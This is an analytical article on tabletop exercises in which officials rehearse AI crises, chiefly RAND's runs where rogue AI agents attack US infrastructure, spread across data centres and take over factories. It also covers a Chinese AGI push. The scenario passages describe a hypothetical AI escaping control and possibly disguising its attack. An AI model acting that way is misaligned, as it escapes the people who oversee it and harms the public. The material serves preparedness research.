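# Tabletop exercises on rapid AI progress with government officials

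## What a tabletop exercise is and why officials play them about AI

A tabletop exercise is a facilitated discussion in which people in assigned roles respond to an unfolding fictional crisis. Emergency planners, armed forces and central banks use the format to rehearse their responses to floods, attacks and bank failures without deploying people or equipment. Since about 2024, research institutes and governments have run exercises for current and former officials in which the crisis comes from artificial intelligence (AI) advancing faster than anyone has planned for. In some, the players act as the US National Security Council while AI agents that nobody controls attack the country's infrastructure. Other exercises have taken place in European capitals and for members of the US Congress. The organisers watch what the players decide and, often more usefully, what they ask for but do not have.

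### Formats that go by similar names

Tabletop exercises are also called games, as *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) notes in its account of four rogue-AI sessions at RAND, a US research organisation with a long history of defence work. The formats differ mainly in who decides what happens next.

In a tabletop exercise, the organisers have usually written the next stage of the scenario in advance, so the players' choices shape the discussion but not the events. A wargame is a game of conflict or competition in which players' choices change what happens next, so it needs adjudication, a way of settling what results from the players' actions. Adjudication takes procedures and staff. In the Cold War Game that RAND's social scientists built in the 1950s, teams playing the United States, the Soviet Union and Western Europe sent their moves in secret to referees, who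 could leak part of a move, or a false version of it, to the other side. A separate "Committee on Nature" introduced famines, inventions and the deaths of important people. The fourth run (a run is one playing of a scenario with one group of participants) took up practically all the working time of 13 people for April 1956, according to *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021), a history of the game.

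A decision game strips all this down to one dilemma, in which participants are given a situation, choose what to do, and explain their choice. A scenario workshop has no roles or story, and participants discuss several possible futures without playing any of them through. The Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, held a full-day workshop of this kind with Canada's Privy Council Office in spring 2025. According to the event's report, *AI National Security Scenarios*, participants read a background paper beforehand and then split into groups.

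*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) compares the decision game, the tabletop exercise and the full wargame by length, adjudication and the data each produces. The workshop can also be compared on these measures. The lengths below are approximate, and many real events fit partly in two rows.

| Format | Rough length | Roles | What settles the outcome | What organisers record |
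|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision game | Minutes to an hour or two | Often one role for everybody | Usually nothing: play stops at the decision | The choice and the reasons for it |
| Tabletop exercise | Two hours to two days | Assigned offices, lightly played | A script or the facilitator | Questions, disagreements, requests |
| Full wargame | Several hours to several weeks | Competing teams | Referees, rules or a model | Moves and their results, plus the discussion |
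| Scenario workshop | Around a day | None | Nothing: no story unfolds | Points made about each future |

RAND's AI exercises take two hours, which puts them at the short end of the second row. At the long end, RAND's *A Wargame Method for Assessing Risk and Resilience of Military Command-and-Control Organizations* describes an exercise on military command structures that takes one or two days and 12 to 24 people. It is a tabletop exercise, but the title uses the word "wargame", so the labels are only a rough guide.

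RAND has seventy years of wargaming experience, but it has also chosen the simpler tabletop format. *"The Day After..." Study* (Millot, Molander and Wilson, 1993) explains why RAND did so for an earlier series on the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers considered games in which one team played the United States and another played a new nuclear power, but decided against them. Each game might develop differently, which would make it hard to compare the groups' proposals, and running the games would distract the researchers from watching the players. They also rejected a questionnaire, partly because percentages would suggest more precision than they could honestly offer. A fixed script gives every group the same problem, but no opponent responds to the players' decisions, so a tabletop exercise can fail to expose a plan that a clever adversary would defeat.

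### The working parts

An exercise begins with a scenario. RAND sets its AI crises 12 to 18 months in the future and tells players to assume that politics and technology otherwise look much as they do today. Play proceeds in turns, and in each one the players receive new information and then make decisions. The exercises that Smith and colleagues describe have two turns. In the first, a subject expert briefs the players, who ask questions and argue about what to do. The second starts with another briefing, usually with worse news.

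Ten to 16 people take part, and they need no preparation. Each player speaks for the interests of an office, such as the Treasury, but need not imitate any real official who has held it. This makes it easy to find enough players, but the notes record what a particular person would do with an office, which may differ from what the office itself would do.

The facilitator leads the discussion and in many formats decides what happens next in the story. In RAND's version, the facilitator also plays the National Security Advisor, who has called the meeting. Dedicated notetakers record which uncertainties the decisions depended on and which capabilities and playbooks (response plans written before a crisis) the players wanted. They note both what players ask for and what the discussion implies would be useful, so some of the analysts' judgment enters the record before anyone drafts a report.

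The public eventually sees the after-action report, in which the organisers describe what participants said and decided, and draw conclusions from it. Each RAND report combines several runs of one scenario and attributes no remark to a named person. Smith and colleagues sort their players into categories such as current or former principals (cabinet-level officials), government staff, and senior or junior analysts, but then report only what "participants" wanted. An official who cannot be quoted by name is freer to admit that a department has no plan. But the reader can't tell whether a request came from a former deputy secretary or a junior analyst, and those deserve different weight. Millot and colleagues were slightly more open in their 1993 nuclear study, listing the participants by name in an appendix but attributing views to "many" or "most" of them.

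### What a game can be for

Elizabeth Bartels, a game design specialist at RAND, distinguishes four purposes of policy games, which Gruetzemacher and colleagues set out in their paper. Organisers can use a game to explore a system, learning what the parts of a problem are and how they affect one another. They can vary conditions by running the same game again with one thing changed and comparing the results. They can also use a game to help players come up with options nobody had thought of, or to evaluate players' performance against a standard.

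RAND's published AI exercises are mostly exploratory, and they also produce new options. In some future runs, Smith and colleagues may give players a tool for rapid attribution (working out who or what caused an attack). Comparing those runs with the earlier ones would show how much the tool helps. They also intend to give players a finished playbook to critique. Each of these designs addresses a different question, and sponsors do not always notice which one their exercise addresses. In War on the Rocks' *Getting the Most out of Your Wargame*, Bartels advises sponsors that broad questions tend to produce topics for further study, while focused questions tend to produce specific hypotheses.

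An article in Lawfare distinguishes wargames used for teaching from those used for exploration and analysis. An organiser who wants to teach already knows the lesson, steers the group towards it and counts the event a success if the players leave better prepared. Researchers who want to learn from the players have to assume that the players know something the researchers don't, and should steer as little as they can. One two-hour session can serve both aims, but they require opposite approaches from the facilitator.

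*The Power of Games to Drive Policy Outcomes*, from Singapore's Civil Service College, argues for games as training because officials need tacit knowledge, which people acquire by doing rather than from a manual, and games are a shortcut to it. The argument seems right for the general skill of deciding under pressure, but weaker for the substance of an AI crisis. In *What Can You Learn from a Game?* (1996), a chapter on simulation games for policy, Edward Parson doubted that games were a good way to teach decision-makers the essentials of a complex problem, because such teaching presumes that the designers have built in insights that are "true, important, relatively enduring". No government has yet had to deal with AI agents that have taken over its infrastructure, so whoever writes that scenario has to guess what it should teach.

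Playing also changes players' views, which makes those views harder to treat as data. *Strategic War ... in Cyberspace* (Molander, Riddile and Wilson, 1996) reports that in RAND's 1990s exercises on attacks against computer networks, participants took the threat far more seriously the more they learned about it and debated it. The facts may have persuaded them, or the hours they spent inside an alarming story may have. A record of the discussion alone is not enough to tell which, and the same problem applies to any AI exercise whose players come out worried.

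### The argument for rehearsing an AI crisis

The case for these exercises rests on several premises, some stronger than others. The first, which few people in the field would dispute, is that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could have very large effects, but nobody can say what form they will take. AGI roughly means AI that matches people at nearly all intellectual work, though definitions are disputed, and some writers emphasize how quickly such a system might pass human level.

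The second premise is that governments will therefore make most of their AI policy in response to incidents. Smith and colleagues take this from a 2025 working paper on contingency plans by Joel Predd, a RAND engineer and one of their co-authors. The reasoning is that officials cannot legislate against a harm they cannot yet describe, so they will act after an incident. Predd makes a similar case with Matan Chorev in RAND's *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (2025), where the September 11 attacks, the Arab revolutions and the war in Ukraine are examples of events that drove leaders' choices. The forecast is plausible, but because the examples are all cases in which events did drive policy, they are little evidence of how often a law passed in quiet times has prevented a crisis.

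Another claim is that officials have no time to think in a crisis, so they use whatever they already have. *You (Yes You) Need a February 2020 Checklist for AI Policy* (2026), an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives examples. After September 11, the US government turned existing reports on intelligence reform into law. In 2008, Ben Bernanke, who chaired the US central bank, could draw on years of academic work on financial panics and the Great Depression. If this claim is right, the useful work happens before a crisis, when some of it is also easier. Chatham House, a British think tank, points out that governments drafting a crisis framework in calm times can put off disputes over enforcement and burden-sharing until it is time to approve it.

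The last premise is that games are a good way to find out what the plans should contain. Smith and colleagues cite Parson for the view that gaming suits problems whose parts and relationships are still unknown. His support is narrower than the citation suggests. He judged games unsuitable for most experiments, since nobody can repeat a complex game under controlled conditions, and he thought most of their value so far had come from prompting creativity and insight. He also thought a "sober, critical" debriefing was essential, with players free to attack the game's design. RAND's procedure has players look back at their first responses and sometimes consider what could have been done earlier to prevent the crisis. Neither step has them judge whether the scenario was sensible. Parson's chapter therefore supports using an exercise to find questions and candidate plans, but gives much less support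 to treating the players' agreement as a sign that a plan would work.

Officials may rehearse the wrong crisis, and a plan made for one crisis can do harm in another. The LessWrong essay accepts that anyone who prepares for a particular crisis will probably guess wrong, but argues that an imperfect plan still beats none. One of its own examples suggests otherwise. After September 11, officials turned to a ready-made answer, Iraq as the enemy, that did not fit the event. The same mistake could happen with AI. In RAND's rogue-AI exercise, players thought that the right responses to a Chinese attack and to an uncontrolled AI would be incompatible, because one called for mobilising against China and the other for working closely with it. A government that had practised only for a Chinese attack could do real damage if it faced an uncontrolled AI.

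RAND's players partly answered this by looking for no-regret actions, steps worth taking whatever the cause of the crisis turns out to be. They proposed strengthening cyberdefences around critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots and vehicles. Stronger cyberdefences fit the label best, because isolating a data centre that turns out not to be compromised does harm that someone will regret.

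Other RAND researchers rely less on predicting the crisis. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, favour measures that would help the United States avoid disaster whichever course AI takes. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, expects that damaging AI incidents may become a lasting part of life and argues for general resilience. If they are right, exercises are most useful when organisers run many different scenarios and keep the requests that recur. Repeating one scenario cannot show which requests recur across different ones.

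### From the Cold War Game to AI

The format is decades old. RAND's mathematicians built a Cold War Game in 1954, and in one early round the two superpowers opened with hydrogen bombs. The social scientists thought that design was absurdly unrealistic and made their own. They played it four times in 1955 and 1956, and State Department officers took part in the last run. None of these four games went nuclear, and the design spread to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the State Department. In the early 1990s RAND developed the Day After exercise, in which players work through a short crisis in turns and sometimes then consider what could have been done earlier. More than 200 people played the four nuclear scenarios that Millot and colleagues report. RAND then applied the method to information warfare. Nextgov's *Geography no safeguard against information warfare* (1996) describes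 "The Day After... in Cyberspace", which senior security officials and executives of telecommunications and computer companies played from January to June 1995.

Role-play about AI came later and from outside government. Gruetzemacher and colleagues trace it to a first session in July 2017. That session grew into Intelligence Rising, a game about the race to build advanced AI, whose facilitators had overseen 43 games by 2024. RAND launched its initiative on the geopolitics of AGI in December 2023, according to Mitre and Predd in *On the Geopolitics of AGI*. By October 2025 its team had completed 52 runs using nine scenarios. Rich Girven, one of its researchers, counted more than 1,400 player hours, which works out to about 13 people per two-hour session. He described the aim as "not prediction but preparedness". The first after-action report, by Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) and also titled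 *Infinite Potential*, appeared that month, and more followed in 2026. By August 2026 RAND reported "hundreds" of simulations on its page *"Day After" AGI Games*, and company leaders, academics and international partners had joined the policymakers as players.

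## RAND's simulated National Security Council and the rogue-AI cyberattack

RAND runs its AGI exercises on a platform called Infinite Potential, both for its own staff and for outside groups. Four of the after-action reports describe 46 runs. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) covers six runs about a Chinese dash for AGI. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) covers ten runs about an AI-made virus, with 119 players. *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Shenk, Girven and colleagues, 2026) covers 26 runs about economic disruption. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) covers four runs about loss of control, in which AI systems act against the wishes of those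 responsible for them and nobody can readily stop them. This last report also gives enough detail to follow a player's question through to a recommendation.

### How a session runs

In the rogue-AI runs, players acted as the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level National Security Council meeting that advises the President. Players in some other groups in the series hold no office and draw on their own experience. RAND set a date only once it was confident that at least ten people from varied professions would attend.

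Turn 1 opened with intelligence reports and public information about the crisis. The players' fictional staffs had prepared courses of action for them to debate. At the end of turn 2, the facilitator asked the players to judge their earlier advice given what they now knew. Some groups then backcast, which means working backwards from a crisis to find earlier actions that could have prevented or softened it.

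Backcasting fits the reasoning behind the series. In *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, Chorev and Predd of RAND expected that some measures that look infeasible or unnecessary today will look urgent and obvious in hindsight. Backcasting is a low-effort way to give officials a little of that hindsight in advance. But this hindsight comes from a fictional scenario, so the measures that come to look obvious are the ones that would have stopped the events in that scenario.

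The exercise lasts two hours and has 12 or 13 players. Each turn takes roughly an hour, including the briefing, so the average player has less than five minutes to speak per turn. In that time a group can discover that it needs a plan for shutting down robots, but it can't write one. RAND accepted the limit because nobody knows which kinds of expertise an AGI crisis would require, and the designers wanted a format that they could repeat with many different audiences.

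Setting the exercise 12 to 18 months ahead in an otherwise unchanged world involves a similar trade-off. Players work with today's agencies and laws, so the gaps they find are gaps in a real government. But the assumption favours the attacker, because the scriptwriters can give AI agents new abilities while the defenders keep roughly their current vulnerabilities. If better AI also helps people find and repair weaknesses before a crisis, real defenders may by then have some of what the players lacked.

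### From notes to findings

Smith and colleagues sorted the discussions into key issues, capabilities and playbooks. A key issue is a judgment that the players' advice depended on, such as whether a foreign government had launched the attack. Key issues often showed up as tension or open disagreement among the players. A capability is something the players wished they had.

A single request can lead to a key issue, a capability and a playbook. In every run, players wondered whether they could switch off the most dangerous machines without switching off everything, and the analysts recorded this as a key issue. From it they derived a capability, targeted shutdown with the help of the companies that build and operate the machines. They then added a playbook for doing this without catastrophic effects on residents. Each category calls for different work. Resolving an issue takes research or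 intelligence, building a capability takes money and staff, and writing a playbook takes planners' time.

RAND's earlier Day After exercises had a similar output. RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare* set out to identify the key issues in attacks on information systems, explore their consequences and find starting points for policy. Neither project aimed to measure how well the players performed. Girven has described the AGI runs as a growing body of evidence on how people reason under uncertainty, including how the quality of decisions changes as technology speeds up. But the rogue-AI report does not score the quality of decisions, so it can support claims about what players wanted but not about whether they decided well.

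The analysts who had watched the sessions reviewed the notes afterwards and picked out the judgments they thought mattered most. They did not require a judgment to appear in a minimum number of runs, so the numbered list can include a request from a single group alongside one that all four groups made. They also adjusted the scenario and the courses of action slightly between runs to sharpen the discussion, so the four groups did not face exactly the same problem.

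### The Robot Insurgency script

The four runs took place over two months, beginning in spring 2025. RAND set the scenario in late 2025 and early 2026, somewhat closer than the usual 12 to 18 months ahead.

When turn 1 begins, a huge cyberattack has hit cyber-physical systems (machines and equipment controlled by computers) across the United States, including autonomous vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power networks. In Los Angeles, 26 people are dead. A fictional intelligence assessment reports similar attacks around the world, and nobody can establish who is behind them. The government is considering military options against states that may be implicated, as well as a shutdown of digital systems. The players have to advise the President on how to act without knowing the culprit and how to prevent another attack.

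Turn 2 takes place a week later. The government now has confirmation that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack and that no person or state controls them. The agents have spread through digital systems worldwide and begun to take over factories, and they are undermining economies, armed forces and society. They have no known motive and do not communicate.

The script combines a state's use of AI for a large cyberattack with the loss of control over a powerful AI, two dangers that officials might otherwise study separately. Smith and colleagues reasoned that a rogue AI would be software and would act, at least initially, through computer networks. A government would therefore see much the same thing in the first days of either crisis, which makes turn 1 a fair test of how officials decide when they don't know which one they face.

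In Turn 2, however, the evidence always points to a rogue AI, so no group had to continue into a second week in which it pointed to Beijing. The runs therefore show much more about what people want when they face a rogue AI than about how they would conduct a confrontation with China after an AI-enabled attack.

### Who played the four runs

Fifty people took part, of whom 17 were current or former US officials. The groups differed so much that the average is misleading.

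| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former principals | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Current or former government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 10 |
| Senior analysts | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 18 |
| Junior analysts | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 | 15 |
| All players | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 | 50 |

The players in Run 4 were all officials, and they made up 11 of the 17 officials who took part. Run 3 had one official among 12 players, and nine of the others were junior analysts. In two of the groups, principals played committee roles they had direct experience with.

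The serving officials included political appointees and civil servants in middle and senior posts, along with several military officers. RAND invited people from the Departments of War (formerly Defense), State, the Treasury and Commerce, and from the intelligence community. The former officials included deputy secretaries and other senior appointees from several administrations, and civil servants who had worked on national security and technology policy. RAND started with people whose current or last office dealt significantly with AI policy, then added people from agencies that AGI might affect, people whom invitees recommended, and policymakers who had shown an interest in AI. It wanted technical and non-technical policymakers in the same room because both would probably have a say in a real crisis.

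A request that came up in all four runs carries some weight because the groups were so different. Eleven officials made it, and so did a group of mostly junior analysts. But every group used the same script, so the request could still be a reaction to it. Requests from only one or two runs are harder to weigh because Smith and colleagues do not say which runs they came from. A worry raised only by the officials in run 4 would deserve more attention than one raised only in run 3.

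### Deciding who did it

In turn 1, all four groups argued about who was responsible for the cyberattack, which kept them from doing almost anything else. Each possible culprit required a different response, and those responses conflicted.

The players saw no way to combine the responses that the three possible attackers would require. If China had launched the attack, they would consider it an act of war and want an assertive response that would forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists had done it, the United States might need a broad international coalition, preferably including China. If a rogue AI was responsible, the United States would need to cooperate quickly with China to lock down networks before the agents spread further.

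Mistakes in either direction could be very harmful. If the United States mobilised against China when a rogue AI was responsible, it would drive away a necessary partner and risk a war while the agents kept spreading. Offering China close cooperation after a Chinese attack could give it information about American networks and time to prepare its next move.

Waiting for proof also carried risks. Every group wanted to know whether more attacks were coming, and not knowing pushed players towards more aggressive responses and preventive measures, even disruptive ones. Players felt the most pressure to act when they knew least about whom to act against. In every run, several players therefore wanted the government to invest in rapid analysis and attribution of AI-enabled cyberattacks.

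The players wanted to know who had built or owned the agents and, separately, whether the attack was deliberate or an accident. If a Chinese company's model had escaped its developers' control, China would be the origin of the attack but not the attacker, and its engineers might be the people best placed to help stop it. If an American company's model had escaped in the same way, Washington would have to ask China for patience. The outline of turn 2 specifies that nobody controls the agents, but not who built or owned them.

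The script also makes attribution easier than it would be for real officials, because players receive reliable confirmation after a week. In a real crisis, confirmation might take much longer, or agencies might disagree about it. If Washington was known to answer a Chinese attack with mobilisation and a rogue AI attack with cooperation, a Chinese attacker would also have reason to make its work look like a rogue AI's. A sufficiently capable rogue AI would have reason to make its attack look Chinese. Fast attribution is only useful if it withstands deliberate deception, and a quick wrong answer could be worse than none. RAND's idea of giving future players a rapid attribution tool could test this, provided the tool is sometimes wrong and the players know that it can be.

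### Acting without an answer

The players' no-regret list (stronger cyberdefences, isolation of suspect data centres, plans for neutralising robots and vehicles) had to make sense whoever had attacked.

RAND also uses the phrase in a more demanding sense on its *Planning and Preparedness* page, where a no-regret investment is one that benefits society whether or not a new risk materialises. Stronger cyberdefences meet both standards, since criminals and foreign intelligence services attack the same networks anyway. A plan for neutralising robots meets only the players' standard, because it would help against any culprit who turned robots into weapons but would bring little benefit if nobody did.

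Some requests that the players made later in the session seem to meet RAND's stricter test better than parts of their own no-regret list do. Backup systems for finance, food and health care would be useful after an earthquake or an ordinary software failure, as would communications that keep working when the main networks fail. The case for these requests doesn't depend on a rogue AI being likely, which should make them easier to defend in a budget dispute.

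### What the players found missing

Many players thought that existing capabilities would not be enough to handle even the attack in turn 1. If a rogue AI had spread as widely as it does in turn 2, an effective response might be almost impossible. That judgment shifted attention from clever crisis management to what would have to be built beforehand. Some requests were much more common across the groups than others.

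| What players wanted | Runs in which it came up |
|---|---|
| Rapid attribution of AI-enabled attacks | All four |
| A way to judge whether more attacks are coming | All four |
| Selective shutdown of dangerous machines | All four |
| Means of attacking a rogue AI | All four |
| Backups for critical infrastructure | All four |
| International cooperation, including with China | All four |
| AI tools for cyberdefence | All four, from at least some players |
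| A plan for communicating with the public | Two |
| Attention to security and civil rights when building in shutdown switches | Two |
| Communications that a rogue AI has not compromised | One |

Smith and colleagues give no count for other requests, including those for a list of infrastructure to disconnect, estimates of the side effects of emergency measures, and insight into a rogue AI's motives.

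#### Switching off some machines but not all

The players wanted to take systems offline both to stop hijacked cars and drones from being used as weapons and to keep the attackers from reaching targets such as water plants. In both cases, they doubted that the government could act with any precision.

All four groups questioned whether a large-scale shutdown of the machines that might serve as weapons was possible, and they considered the government's current ability to carry one out poor. A selective shutdown would require officials to know which machines are in use across the country and which are vulnerable. They would also need working arrangements with the companies that make, sell and operate the machines. Many robots come from abroad, so some of those companies would be outside the United States and might have no particular reason to cooperate with the US government.

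Shutdown switches and manual backups looked like a partial solution, but they raised new problems. If attackers already control a machine's software, a switch that works through the same software may do nothing, and some players concluded that the switch would have to be physically part of the machine. The two groups that discussed switches while backcasting raised concerns about security and civil rights. A switch that could stop every delivery robot or private car in a city would give the government considerable power over residents, and a hacker who gained control of a networked version could cause the very outage officials were trying to avoid. The players also doubted that the government could work with so many manufacturers.

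Players had no list of potential victims and no clear idea of which infrastructure to defend or how, so they began with the critical infrastructure sectors that the Department of Homeland Security defines. Those sectors are too broad to show which pumping station, for example, to disconnect first. Smith and colleagues do not name Homeland Security among the departments that participants came from, which may partly explain the gap. An official who worked on infrastructure protection every day might have known of a better list, or might have confirmed that none exists.

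Even with a good list, the players would face a hard choice, because disconnecting systems also hurts people. They asked how much damage their emergency measures would do to the economy and society, and nobody could give them an estimate. Without one, a committee can't compare the harm from disconnecting a power network with the harm from leaving it exposed. This looks like one of the easier gaps to close, because analysts could estimate the effects of particular shutdowns now, without knowing anything about the AI that might make them necessary.

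All four groups feared that by turn 2 the agents would have compromised some infrastructure beyond easy recovery. They wanted to be able to reset essential services to clean backups.

#### Depending on companies

Once the players learned that AI agents were responsible, they hoped to capture copies of the model, work out what it could do and design countermeasures, all within days. That takes people who understand advanced AI, and many players pointed out that most of them work in private companies. The government would also have limited means of watching the agents' behaviour directly, so it would need information from whoever owned or operated the affected networks.

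The players did not agree on a remedy. Some thought the government could build its own team, while others preferred an arrangement for bringing in AI companies at short notice. But a government team would have to keep up with companies that may have more advanced systems. Companies have the skills, but if the rogue agents descended from one company's model, the government would be relying on a business that could lose a great deal by describing the accident honestly. An agreement made before any incident could at least specify who must hand over what, and how quickly.

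In every run, at least some players also argued that the country would need AI to defend against AI-enabled attacks. They wanted a playbook for continuing AI research and development during a cyberattack, so that new defensive tools could reach the networks quickly. That would be hard to do while isolating suspect data centres, because those data centres might supply the large amounts of computing power that AI research needs. A useful playbook would have to specify which data centres stay on for defensive work and who checks that the agents have not reached them.

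Nearly all of these plans depend on officials being able to talk to people outside the room. In turn 2, every group recommended large-scale coordination with companies, other governments and civil society. Only one group is recorded as pointing out that the agents would probably have compromised much of the world's telecommunications, making ordinary calls and messages unreliable. If that group was right, most of what the other three groups recommended would have required trusted communications first. This is the best example of why the number of runs in which a point came up is a poor guide to its importance.

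#### Fighting an opponent that does not talk

All four groups wanted to counterattack in turn 2, but none knew how. Their ideas ranged from isolating a single infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which damage electronic equipment with a burst of energy.

A month after the report on these exercises appeared, one of its co-authors examined more extreme responses in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025). The paper considers a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, a global internet shutdown, and specialised AI tools for use against the rogue system. Vermeer chose measures that one country could in principle carry out quickly and alone, whereas the players had mostly wanted cooperation. He told Vox that people discussing such scenarios "throw out these wild options as viable possibilities". A rogue AI would be hard to stop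 partly because current models already run across several data centres, and a rogue one could copy itself to any other servers it could reach. Isolating one infected site would then accomplish little, and destroying every copy might mean destroying large parts of the internet.

That is a serious problem for the players' escalating list of options. The mild measures may fail against agents that have spread as far as those in turn 2. An electromagnetic pulse strong enough to stop the agents would damage hospitals, banks and communications, the same services the players hoped to restore from backups. The exercise can show that a group of officials will turn to such a weapon within two hours, but not whether it would work, because the script has no third turn in which the players find out.

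Some players tried to understand the opponent instead. The agents were silent and had no known motives, so players could only guess what they would do. Players wanted to better understand what might motivate a rogue AI and how to communicate with one. They also wanted rules of engagement, the instructions that tell forces when and how they may act, for an adversary that exists mainly in computer networks. The script describes many agents, but the resulting requests mostly refer to "a rogue AI agent". If the agents act separately, they may have no common intention to discover, and an agreement with one would not bind the rest.

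#### A channel to Beijing

In turn 2, players in all four runs considered international cooperation vital, including with China. They thought diplomats would struggle to arrange it in the few days the scenario allowed, so they wanted a back channel, an unofficial or discreet line of communication, in place beforehand. Officials on both sides could use it to learn about the danger of a rogue AI and later to coordinate a response.

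The same players worried that China or another state would take advantage of the crisis, and they asked for flexible ways to deter attacks while the United States was occupied with the agents. In turn 1 they had described confronting China and cooperating with it as incompatible, but in turn 2 they wanted some of each. The two may be compatible at a lower intensity. A government can keep its forces alert and warn a rival privately while sharing technical information about a common threat, even if it can't do so during a full mobilisation. But Beijing may mistake a warning that Washington intends as a deterrent for preparation for war, particularly when neither side can be sure who attacked.

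A back channel would also help with that problem. Smith and colleagues list it as a capability for dealing with a rogue AI, after attribution, but it might be even more useful in turn 1, when each government could tell the other what it was seeing on its own networks. China is one of the suspects at that point, so American officials would have reason to doubt what they heard. Still, the intelligence assessment in the script reports attacks worldwide, and evidence of damage to Chinese systems would be relevant to the question that every group got stuck on.

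#### What to tell the public

Two groups discussed how the public would react. In turn 1 they mainly wanted to prevent a panic that would interfere with their preferred response. In turn 2 they discussed the harder problem that people who learned of a rogue AI in their machines might try to deal with the machines on their own. The players wanted a way to track the public's mood and perception of the threat, and messages prepared in advance.

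The players disagreed about what the messages should tell people to do. Some thought a threat on this scale might justify something like civil defence, in which civilians help protect the country and might even destroy machines that could be dangerous. Others objected that vigilantes could wreck systems needed to end the crisis and make the damage worse. Both positions have some merit in the scenario. The government has no reliable way to shut down selected machines, so having citizens physically destroy them may be the only way to target them, but citizens can't tell an infected robot from a clean one any better than the government can.

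Neither group reached a consensus, though both agreed that the government would need effective messages whatever it decided. The government can't write those messages until it decides whether to tell people to destroy their robots or leave them alone.

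## RAND's exercises on a Chinese AI lead, an AI-made virus and mass job loss

Nobody controlled the AI agents in RAND's rogue-AI runs, so the players had no government to threaten and no company to hold responsible. In RAND's other scenarios, most of the trouble comes from what people do with AI, which gives players more options and more to argue about. Smith and colleagues explain that RAND intends each scenario to be both an acute crisis and a signpost on the way to a future transformed by AI. The level of AI progress varies by scenario.

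| Scenario | Runs | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Two Moonshots | 6 | China starts a crash programme to build AGI, then an American company claims to have it |
| Cyber Surprise | 6 | China deploys an AI system for cyber operations that is superior to American ones |
| Viral Uplift | 10 | An AI-generated virus escapes by accident, and others try to acquire similar weapons |
| Economic Crisis; Business and Civil Society | 26 together | Advanced AI severely disrupts the economy |

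### Two Moonshots: a Chinese programme and an American claim

At the start of turn 1, US intelligence agencies report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided on a $200 billion programme to achieve AGI within 12 months. In turn 2, a leading American AI company asks the US government for direct support because its system has crossed a performance threshold that the company considers AGI.

The crisis at this point consists of two technical claims, and Predd and colleagues report that players saw the need to judge whether each was true. The Chinese timetable only makes sense if AGI is about a year's work away. The company's claim is more direct, but the company is asking for help and would gain if officials believed it. Girven lists four needs that the six runs had in common: credible technical verification, a scalable way of dealing with AI developers, rapid analysis of AI threats, and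 the ability to act on short notice.

#### Whether the Chinese plan is believable

Kyle Chan, in written testimony for an April 2026 hearing of the House committee on competition with China, said Chinese AI labs were short of computing power because of limited capital and US export controls on advanced chips. Alibaba, one of the largest Chinese investors in AI, planned to spend over $53 billion in three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025. If Beijing spent the fictional $200 billion within the 12 months, it would be spending about 11 times Alibaba's planned yearly rate and two and a half times what Microsoft spent.

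So the programme would be very large, but not implausibly large for a government. It would solve the shortage of capital but not the shortage of chips, because China can't legally buy the chips that Washington withholds from it. A player who wanted to test the 12-month timetable could start by asking where the computing power would come from. Intelligence agencies can investigate that much more easily than whether a particular research idea will lead to AGI.

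Specialists also disagree about whether Beijing wants such a programme. The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* argues that AGI is a top priority in the Party's increasingly centralised technology planning. Its evidence includes the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, founded in 2020 with support from the city government and the science ministry. By contrast, Geopolitechs' *A Davos Discussion on China’s “AI+” Policy* reports on a panel that included a senior Tencent executive and the founder of the start-up Moonshot AI. The panellists broadly agreed that China treats AI as a way to raise productivity across the economy and does not see itself in a race to AGI.

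Chinese executives at Davos have good reasons to sound unthreatening, so their account should be treated with some caution. But the two descriptions are compatible, because a government can fund an AGI institute for years while putting most of its effort into getting factories and hospitals to use existing AI. The fictional programme would be a sharp change from that approach, and officials who saw signs of it would want to know why Beijing had changed its policy. If the reason was fear of an American lead, some of the responses that players considered would increase that fear.

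#### What being first is worth

Players debated exactly how the United States would be in danger if China reached AGI before an American company did. They wanted the government to be able to find out quickly whether getting there first would give China a lead that rivals couldn't easily erase (a first-mover advantage), and what that advantage would consist of.

The answer mattered because some options for helping American AI development could also damage stability between the two countries, including in a crisis. How seriously players took those options depended on what they thought the first mover would gain. This seems reasonable, since a government might risk a confrontation to avoid permanent inferiority but would be foolish to risk one over a short-lived lead.

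Yusuf Mahmood, testifying for the same hearing, estimated that Chinese AI was about seven months behind American AI, and Chan's estimate was several months or more. If the company in turn 2 really has AGI and the gap stays the same, China would have its own AGI in about seven months. If the American system could greatly speed up AI research, the gap might grow during that time until China could no longer close it. If the system mostly did ordinary office work at lower cost, a seven-month lead would hardly affect the balance of power. The length of the lead therefore matters less than what the leader can do with it, and a company's claim to have reached AGI is weak evidence of what its system can do.

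Players who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to hinder Chinese progress or speed up American progress. Those who stressed safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage for an understanding with China that would protect people in the longer term.

These two disagreements are separate, so a player could think both that AGI gives its first owner a decisive advantage and that building it quickly is extremely dangerous. That player has the hardest choice, because slowing down risks handing China the advantage and speeding up risks a disaster that would hit both countries. An agreement with Beijing would address both worries, but only if each side could check that the other was keeping to it. The players' wish for verification therefore extends to China, where American officials have much less access than they do to a company in California.

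#### How much time is left

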